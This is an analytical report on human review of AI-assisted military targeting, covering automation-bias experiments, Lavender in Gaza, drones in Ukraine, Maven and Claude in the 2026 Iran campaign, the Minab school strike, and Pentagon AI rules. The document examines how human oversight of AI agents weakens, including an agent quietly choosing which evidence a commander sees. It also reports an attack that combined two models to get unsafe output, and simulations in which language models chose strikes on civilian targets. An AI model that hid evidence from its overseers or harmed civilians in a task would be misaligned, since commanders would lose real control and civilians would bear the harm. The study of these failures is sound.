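For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer because an AI system had recommended it. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

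| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The 3.9 per cent figure understates how often cadets gave in to wrong advice from the machine, because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. The 8.3 per cent estimate, which adjusts for differences such as age and background in AI, is more useful. By either measure, cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

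Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. These figures are probably a poor measure of distrust. The totals behind them almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant and the AI already agreed. If so, a participant who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice.

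Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes courses on AI and on making decisions in combat, helped the cadets, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Other factors could explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots became familiar. The cadets were volunteers, and they were much better at identifying aircraft before they received any advice. Background in AI also didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for being at West Point. The academy could test its training by giving it to a random half of a class first.

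More encouragingly, the cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people in the public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Reviewers can make this distinction only if the military measures a system's error rates and shares them with users.

### Time pressure and workload

The aircraft experiments offer only weak evidence about the effect of haste. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. But those rounds had a time limit three seconds shorter and a more obscured aircraft, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the shorter time limit.

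Older aviation research isolates the effect of workload more clearly. In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The system sometimes missed faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Even with constant reliability, volunteers did well when watching the engines was their only task.

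Reviewers may be most likely to miss a system's errors when the system is dependable and they have other work to do, as staff officers usually do. The Patriot crews of 2003 had very little time and a system that was nearly always right.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews later research on supervising machines. More automation generally improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people become less aware of what is happening and recover less well when the automation fails. In studies of people supervising ships and vehicles remotely, the time available to intervene was one of the best predictors of success and often mattered more than experience.

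Training is therefore unlikely to make up for a severe shortage of time. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, which affected experts as well as beginners. The West Point result may look better because each cadet had one simple task and nothing competing for attention.

Stress can also make people ignore a machine's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading correct information from the ship's combat system. A rushed reviewer can wrongly reject a machine's output as well as wrongly accept it, so a high rejection rate isn't proof of careful review.

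Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports little sign that the Pentagon measures any of this among its own users. A former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat suggested that "the pace and the urgency" of deployment might be the reason. The remark links haste to a missing safeguard, but it is one person's guess, and the urgency could have come from a domestic deadline.

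### When the machine also chooses the evidence

In the aircraft experiments, participants looked at the aircraft and gave an answer before they heard any advice, so they could compare the advice with what they had seen. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of bias because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. An officer who relies on an AI agent may often be unable to check its advice, so the results are a doubtful guide to how well people would supervise agents.

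The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that for some agents, human approval comes too late to matter. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that combine battlefield data from many sources. Suppose a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. Four abilities make the agent useful:

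- Initiative. It decides which cameras to consult, whether to send a drone for another look, and when it is confident enough to report back.
- Interpretation. It decides what conflicting reports mean. It may also have to interpret the rule that tells it when to ask a person.
- Pursuit of goals. It breaks the order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as the situation develops.
- Memory. Earlier missions affect which sensors it trusts, so it may treat two similar-looking situations differently.

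The agent might detect, in three camera feeds, a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing and report the third truck. The commander then approves or rejects a conclusion without knowing which images the agent discarded. In Davidovic's view, the agent's judgements would then best explain why one truck was attacked and another spared.

The first of three objections Davidovic answers is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person needn't decide every step, but thinks an agent that keeps reworking its goals moves too far from its designers' intentions for those intentions to explain the result.

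Another objection is that people could watch the agent as it works. Davidovic considers this the more serious one, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who want human control. But agents process so much data that the people watching would need another AI system to summarise it, and that system would also have to interpret the data.

The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer left out an alibi. The officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers, so Davidovic calls final approval of this kind "little more than window-dressing".

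The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the police officer is human. Commanders have always depended on staff who decide what to show them, so hidden selection is not new. A commander can question a human analyst and hold them responsible more easily than an agent, but this is a difference of degree. Davidovic's argument is also about systems that militaries are likely to build. Its main illustration is Lattice, battle-management software from the defence company Anduril, but there is no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its centre.

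The argument is strongest when the reviewer sees only what the agent has selected, and weaker when the reviewer has another source of information, as American officers did during the false missile alarms of 1980. A commander who could open the raw footage of all the trucks might well catch the agent's mistake. But checking the footage takes time, and armed forces want these agents mainly to save time. Competitive pressure would therefore discourage the independent checking that makes the review worthwhile.

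### Testing agents for command and control

Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented military testing practices, mostly American, British or from NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For instance, testers usually assume that a system stays the same until someone updates it, but an agent with a memory can change its behavior over time without an update. A military could therefore complete every test it had promised and still know little about how the agent would behave in service.

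Their answer is to make narrower claims that tests can support. The main methods they discuss are:

- Define the job. Testers approve an agent for one role under stated conditions, such as planning supply routes, and not for "command support" in general.
- Grade the whole path. An agent may produce a sensible plan after using a tool it had no authority to use, so testers check each step as well as the result.
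- Put limits in ordinary code. A separate program blocks certain actions unless a person has approved them, whatever the language model decides.
- Repeat each scenario. The same order can lead to different plans, and testers need to know how much they vary.
- Test agents together and plant faults. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent from either model alone.
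- Keep testing after deployment, and give each approval an expiry date.

Fixed limits, which Davidovic also recommends, address part of Davidovic's argument because the agent no longer interprets the rule about when to ask permission. They work well for clear actions, such as firing a weapon or shutting down a server, but they don't help the person giving permission see whether the agent left out something important.

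*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises run with three models that newer ones have since overtaken. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Across the models, the expected harm to civilians from the chosen strikes was higher late in a crisis than early on. The results are weak evidence about current models, but a single-question test could miss this kind of change over time. Because models can differ so much, a military should also repeat its tests when a supplier changes the model.

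None of this tests the human reviewer. Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap in current methods, but they ran no experiments of their own. They also point out that approval rates are hard to interpret, because an officer who approves 99 per cent of an agent's proposals may be supervising an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them.

### Can better screens and training restore judgement?

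Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful than Davidovic. They think the cadets' results suggest that education can reduce automation bias, and they cite research in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with a machine's output and check it independently. For an agent that picks targets, this might mean showing the officer the raw images and asking for a judgement before revealing the recommendation.

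Simply adding an explanation is less promising. In the research that Richard and colleagues review, clearer displays usually help people understand what a machine is doing, though some take more mental effort to use. Explanations can also make people rely on a machine too much, because a good explanation makes a wrong answer sound more plausible.

Davidovic disagrees with Kahn's group less than their conclusions suggest. The cadets could check the machine because the experiment gave them their own view of the aircraft, whereas Davidovic describes reviewers who have no such view. A well-designed interface could give reviewers some of it, but neither side has tested whether a person could use that interface at the speed of a real agent.

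### Rivalry and heavy workloads together

None of these experiments tested whether changing the rival affects how people review work, which is the gap that matters most for human review requirements. Horowitz's 2016 experiment varied the rival but didn't ask anyone to review work. The reviewers in the aircraft experiments were members of the public and cadets, not officers whose job is to approve actions, and those experiments didn't vary the rival. The aviation studies varied workload but involved no enemy.

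Rivalry might make reviewers less careful if they come to believe that delay is dangerous, or more careful because a mistake could start a war. It might also have little effect on the reviewers themselves but lead their superiors to give them ten times as many requests.

A military could test fairly cheaply whether pressure from a rival makes officers review an AI agent's proposals less accurately. Serving officers would review proposals in a simulator, with some wrong ones planted among them. Researchers would tell half the officers, chosen at random, that a rival was about to field a faster system. Within each half, some officers would receive 20 proposals an hour and others 200. The researchers could then separate the effect of the rival from the effect of the workload by comparing how many planted errors each group caught and how many good proposals it rejected. To learn whether commanders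 give each reviewer more proposals when a rival threatens to get ahead, the researchers could let another group of officers set that number.

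## Human review of AI-chosen targets in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

In Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, armed forces have used AI to pick, rank or follow targets while people kept at least some part in the decision to strike. These wars provide more realistic evidence than simulations, but they are much harder to study because armies keep their logs secret and nobody can rerun a war without the competitive pressure. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials with a reputation to protect or insiders who speak anonymously. They infer the rest from public facts, such as the number of strikes in a day.

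### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used to estimate which people in Gaza belonged to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) cites six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software scored each resident by comparing their data with data on known militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

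An officer still had to approve each name. One source quoted in Longreads' *‘Lavender’* (2024) said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to Common Dreams, another officer, whom +972 called B., recalled that they had done other checks at first. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

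Checking a target's sex catches very few mistakes. The armed groups have almost no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list suggests a software error. But if the software confuses a militant with his brother, or with a policeman who has similar contacts, the person it picks is still male, so the officer approves the target.

According to +972, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names from Lavender about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to use the lists. If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

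Someone measured Lavender's error rate before the army loosened its review, which fits the explanation that real gains in reliability led to the change. But one in ten is a high error rate when the result is a bombing. It is hard to tell whether Lavender was worse than the lists analysts had drawn up by hand, because the army has published no error rate for those lists.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It said that the software was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system to identify terrorists, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That rule and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, since an army can require an independent examination but give its officers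 only 20 seconds to do it, which would be dilution.

In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. The same month the New York Times reported that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it continued to follow the law. Both reports relied partly on anonymous officials, but they came from different newsrooms and, like the first investigation, described looser rules.

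Hamas had no comparable AI, so fear of falling behind a rival's technology can't explain these changes. The attack probably explains their timing, because the war that followed gave the army a reason to rush human approval of targets. But at least one influential Israeli officer already saw that approval as an obstacle two years earlier. In 2021 "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200, argued for a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war. AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces an extract in which he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

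### Drones that can lose their pilot in Ukraine

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by watching video sent by radio from an onboard camera. Both armies jam these signals, often from near the target, so the pilot tends to lose the picture just as the drone arrives.

Homing software gets round this problem. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, and the software follows its image for the last few hundred metres without a link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Even if the true gain were half as large, a commander with few drones would find it hard to refuse the software.

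The drones differ in what they leave to a person:

| Type of drone | Who chooses the target | Can a person stop the final approach? | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled | Pilot | Yes, while the link lasts | Often fatal to the mission |
| Fibre-optic | Pilot | Yes | None on the control cable |
| Homing | Pilot, before the final approach | Often not | Little after the lock |
| Self-selecting | Software, within limits that a person sets | Often not | Little |

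The pilot of a homing drone still approves the target, but can't call off the attack after losing the link to the drone. If soldiers beside the target vehicle raise their hands, or a civilian car pulls up next to it, the pilot can no longer steer the drone away. This reduces human control, but far less than letting software decide what to attack.

Some drones may already choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, though this claim deserves some caution because it describes an enemy's weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the record of a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, includes a New York Times report from August 2026 headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." Neither army publishes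 figures on how many of its drones choose their own targets. On the public evidence, pilots still normally approve attacks in 2026 by choosing the target, but attacks without that approval have probably begun.

In Ukraine, enemy action is clearly the main cause. Jamming can make human control of a drone's last few seconds of flight impossible, whereas in Gaza human control was only slow. This fits the prediction that human approval is dropped first where seconds decide the outcome. But both armies also have a way to keep human control despite jamming. Since 2024 they have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block and which keeps the pilot in control to the end. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, but where it works well enough, an army can overcome jamming without giving up control.

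A rival's AI matters more in Ukraine than in Gaza or Iran, because each side can recover the other's drones and copy what works. Its influence is hard to separate from that of jamming, which would make both armies want homing drones even if the enemy had none.

The war has also given operators less time to learn their tools. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes how developers updated Delta, Ukraine's system for combining drone, satellite and sensor data, while units were using it in combat. New features, including automated target recognition, could arrive within days. Frequent updates help fix faults quickly, but an operator who has learned when to distrust one version may have to relearn this for the next.

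### What Maven and Claude did in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Central Command ran the campaign and used Maven Smart System, which incorporated Anthropic's Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

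The sources agree that AI played a large part in the campaign against Iran but disagree about what Claude contributed. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and that the software generated "hundreds" of coordinates on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use, so it had a reason to play down the model's role.

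If Claude sorted a list that analysts had built up over years, people had probably looked at most of the targets before the war. But if Claude proposed new targets, the person who approved a target may have been the first to consider it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement reproduced in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether people reviewed the AI's output "and at what point" (Asia Times, 2026). Their question is more useful than asking who makes the final decision, because Cooper's statement would be true whether an officer spent an hour or 20 seconds on each target.

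Congress had trouble finding out how AI was being used, and even the members best placed to know did not, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the armed services committee, was confident that a human was in the loop. When a senator asked whether AI was helping to choose targets, a general declined to discuss one type of drone in detail at an open hearing, according to a transcript from Capitol Releases. In June, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, proposed requiring a full account in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026).

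Iran had no known equivalent of Maven, so a rival's AI did not force the pace. Cooper praised the tools for letting leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That speed has military value because an enemy who survives the first day can move missiles or shoot back. But the United States chose when to start the war, so it also chose how many targets it needed to have ready. In April, Hegseth told senators "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI for uses that included targeting, as Good Morning America (2026) reported. He was defending the adoption of AI in general, so the remark is weak evidence about why anyone hurried a review in February.

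### How much time 1,000 targets leave

No public record shows how long officers spent on each target in Iran, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that reviewers work eight-hour shifts, do nothing else and need no second opinion.

| Targets in a day | Time for each review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 63 |
| 5,000 | 30 minutes | 313 |
| 5,000 | About 6 minutes | 63 |
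| 5,000 | 20 seconds | 4 |

At 30 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about one eight-hour shift for 63 people. If the same 63 people must review 5,000 targets in that shift, they have about six minutes per target. At the speed the Israeli officer described, four people could review all 5,000 in one shift.

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the book *Project Maven*, report that the programme has reached 5,000 targets in a single day. That figure probably describes how many targets the system can process, because 5,000 strikes in one day would be more than a third of all strikes in the Iran campaign. At the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, 22 people could spend half an hour reviewing each one.

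The US military is large enough that a command could assign 63 people, or even 313, to do 30-minute reviews on the first day of a war, but only if it had already trained them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, calls targeting a moribund career field and says he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He blames two decades of counterterrorism. So the shortage began long before the software arrived, and a faster supply of targets made it matter more, as adoption-capacity theory predicts.

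*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was apparently held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that examines human rights but can't pass laws. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a university ethics centre and two policy institutes, and none represented the Pentagon. Their warning is a reasonable inference from the number of targets, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them.

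### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. A letter from senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) cites reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182. Either total would make the strike one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

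The best available account comes from leaks to several news organisations, which agree on the main steps:

1. The school building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy next door. The official American target database still listed it as a naval facility.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in another intelligence tool. That tool had no connection to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry.
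3. As the war approached, warnings in the databases told users that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", two sources told CNN, in a rush to provide targets.
4. Officers at Central Command used the old data to create the coordinates, according to the preliminary findings that The New York Times (2026) reported in March.

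Nothing made public establishes that AI chose the school in Minab, Iran. Investigators were looking at whether AI models or other software were to blame, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism, but officials were already calling the strike "human error". The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that Maven's Claude-powered tools were not necessarily involved. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role.

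This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners relied on old maps and checked the target against databases that had the embassy in the wrong place.

AI could still have contributed indirectly. If software lets a command strike 1,000 targets on the first day, officers have to verify more old entries beforehand and are more tempted to skip the warnings. This is only a plausible inference, and a command that planned a large opening attack with older tools might have skipped the warnings too.

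A longer review might not have saved the school either, because a reviewer who spent 30 minutes reading the same out-of-date entry would have learned little more than one who spent 20 seconds. The reviewer needed a separate source, such as the 2019 note or a recent picture. Officers had a separate source during the false missile alarms of 1980.

A further check might have found the mistake. American targeting doctrine includes "target vetting", in which intelligence staff test whether the information behind a target is accurate, but commanders don't have to request it. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for this target. An optional safeguard is easy to skip under pressure, because a commander needs no waiver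 to do so and may leave no record.

Another safeguard had weakened before the war, though nobody has attributed this to competition with a rival. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and Hegseth scaled it back dramatically, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had begun to shut down its civilian-harm programme although the law required it to continue, Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported. Nobody can say whether a fully staffed office would have caught the error, but the case shows that a department can weaken a safeguard that the law still requires.

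### What the investigation has released

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which pointed to American responsibility. The Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the evidence in a third stage, which had not begun by early July. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a first report in April, and the command kept it.

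Officials and insiders disagree about why. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Other sources said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director lost his job after the dispute. Both explanations could be partly right, but either way, Central Command restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while commanders who might have learned from them were still launching strikes. Sullivan, the West Point law professor, warned that secrecy could have this effect.

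AP (2026) reported in July that there was still no final public accounting of the strike more than 120 days after it happened. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported, citing officials involved in the investigation, that the military had known within hours that it was responsible. The Iranian state owns PressTV and has an obvious interest in the story, but the claim is consistent with AP's finding that the military had evidence almost immediately.

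### Can AI make targeting more careful?

Supporters of these tools argue that people make many mistakes without them. Stanley testified to Congress that advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". Tired analysts miss things, and before Maven they had to switch between eight separate screens. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, from an American commission on AI (NSCAI), makes a similar case for AI weapons, provided that militaries design, test and use them properly.

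Minab is one of the better arguments for this view. A program that compared every entry in the target database with recent images and public maps could have flagged the school for a person to look at. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want such automated checks. The program would check the whole list in less time than an officer needs for a few entries, and some false alarms wouldn't matter much, because each would require only a second look.

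A model that drafts the legal justification for a strike saves a lawyer time and might remind a hurried one of a rule, but a document that argues for a strike is a poor way to find out whether it is lawful. A lawyer would learn more from software that looked for the strongest reasons not to attack, such as signs of children in the building or intelligence that nobody had confirmed for seven years.

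The accuracy argument also depends on what a command does with the time it saves. Suppose software cuts the work of preparing a target from two hours to 30 minutes. The command can prepare the same number of targets and spend the 90 minutes saved on checking each one, or it can prepare four times as many. Cooper and Hegseth stressed speed in their remarks, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings about Iran chose more targets over more checking.

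Outsiders could test the claim if militaries kept detailed enough records. Kreps proposes recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation. If militaries also recorded how long each review took and the result of each strike, investigators could compare error rates between targets that officers checked quickly and those they checked slowly, and between targets proposed by software and those proposed by analysts. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such figures.

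## The Pentagon's rules on AI, 2012 to 2026

American officers who use AI in war work under rules that the Pentagon began writing in 2012. Most of the texts are public, so anyone can compare the versions and date each change. The texts are much weaker evidence of what officers do, because the Pentagon rarely discusses how it has applied the rules. Audits and staffing figures provide some of the missing information.

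### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has kept the same central requirement since its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not require a human in the loop, because a commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that neither version explains what level is "appropriate". Some vagueness is useful, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone that hunts vehicles near a town. But an officer who thinks a weapon has too little human control can't cite a minimum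 that it fails to meet.

The directive is more specific about process. Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds. Under the current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main steps are:

1. Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design limits where and for how long the drone can attack, that there is a plan for testing it, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
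2. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it.
3. Before the Army fields the drone, senior officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check that operators have adequate training and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
4. If the Army later makes a substantial change to the drone's algorithms or intended targets, it needs both approvals again.

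Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review because they attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt, provided that they target objects and not people. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons.

It is unclear how much effect this review has had. In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the Pentagon had waived it. The review could also have discouraged engineers from proposing such weapons, in which case it was an effective safeguard even though no weapon went through it.

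### What changed in 2023

The Biden administration reissued the directive in January 2023. The new version differs from the earlier one in several important ways, though most coverage treated it as a clarification.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
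| Retesting after changes | Required for any change | Depends more on directions from the testing office |
| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on a drone must not pick new targets | No such sentence |
| Waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause |
| AI | No specific rules | Must follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. No test can "ensure" that a weapon works, so the newer wording is more accurate. Another part of the 2023 text still requires legal reviews. The earlier text prohibited drones that could choose new targets after losing their communications link. Such a drone now counts as an autonomous weapon, so it needs review by three senior officials unless an exemption applies.

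The waiver became easier to request. The 2012 text names three officials together as requesters, while the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) lets any one of four request it. But the 2023 directive added protections, such as a working group to advise the reviewers and limits on the area in which a weapon can attack. Overall, it includes more checks but gives officials more discretion over how thorough those checks should be.

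### Weapons, but not most agents

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and most of the Pentagon's AI agents aren't weapons. It also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. An agent that blocks accounts on an Army network or drafts a supply plan therefore needs no senior review under the directive.

Targeting software is harder to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to find potential targets, point them out to operators and rank the ones selected. But these are functions of a weapon, so a separate program that sends a ranked list of targets to a headquarters, where an officer passes it on to a pilot, arguably falls outside the definition, even if it has more influence over who dies than the missile's software.

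CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, though it could require every update to a large command system to go through a review designed for missiles. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

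Agents that aren't weapons have come under broader and much looser guidance. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend, but none of the five principles requires a person to approve an agent's actions. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work for putting the principles into practice.

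### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three coordinated memos on AI, data and innovation, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarised in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Department of War (2026) sent the main memo, its AI strategy, to senior leaders, combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. In it Hegseth wrote that because military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment is how far an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend.

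Few official documents state the logic of competitive pressure so openly. The sentence can be read as a modest claim, since no AI system is perfectly aligned and a military that waited for one would never field AI at all. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and the balance between them must vary a great deal by task, because a badly aligned agent can get people killed if it ranks targets but wastes only some money if it formats travel claims.

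Three parts of the strategy affect safeguards directly:

- New models. The Pentagon must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the strategy left the question of how to do this to later guidance.
- Waivers. A Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements in testing, contracting and hiring.
- Supplier terms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October 2026, the strategy calls for models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military uses.

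The deadline may affect testing more than the board does. If testers need ten weeks to learn how a model fails at a task, they must either start before its release, which requires the supplier's help, or finish after people have begun using it. A supplier that releases a model every three months would create four such deadlines a year. Testers could keep up by concentrating on a few dangerous uses, but the deadline alone gives them no reason to choose those.

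In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth listed testing among the barriers that the department would now treat as "operational risks" and said "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The board sits under the research office and can take disputes to the deputy secretary, who also decides whether to waive the autonomous weapons review.

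Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. The Pentagon has published no list of the board's waivers, and there is no public evidence that the board has waived this directive. The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires before a major weapons programme goes into full production, but much commercial AI isn't part of any such programme.

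Hegseth also kept the term "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. He said it now meant truthful systems that the department uses securely and lawfully, and that the days of "equitable AI" were over. This resembles the looser use of "safety case" that Khlaaf and West criticised. It also contradicted the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to follow the 2020 principles and lists "equitable" among them. Under that principle, staff are meant to take steps against unintended bias. Such bias could lead a targeting system to mistake one ethnic group's vehicles or clothing for an enemy's, so "equitable" covers more than the social policies Hegseth had in mind.

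### Adoption and assurance in one order

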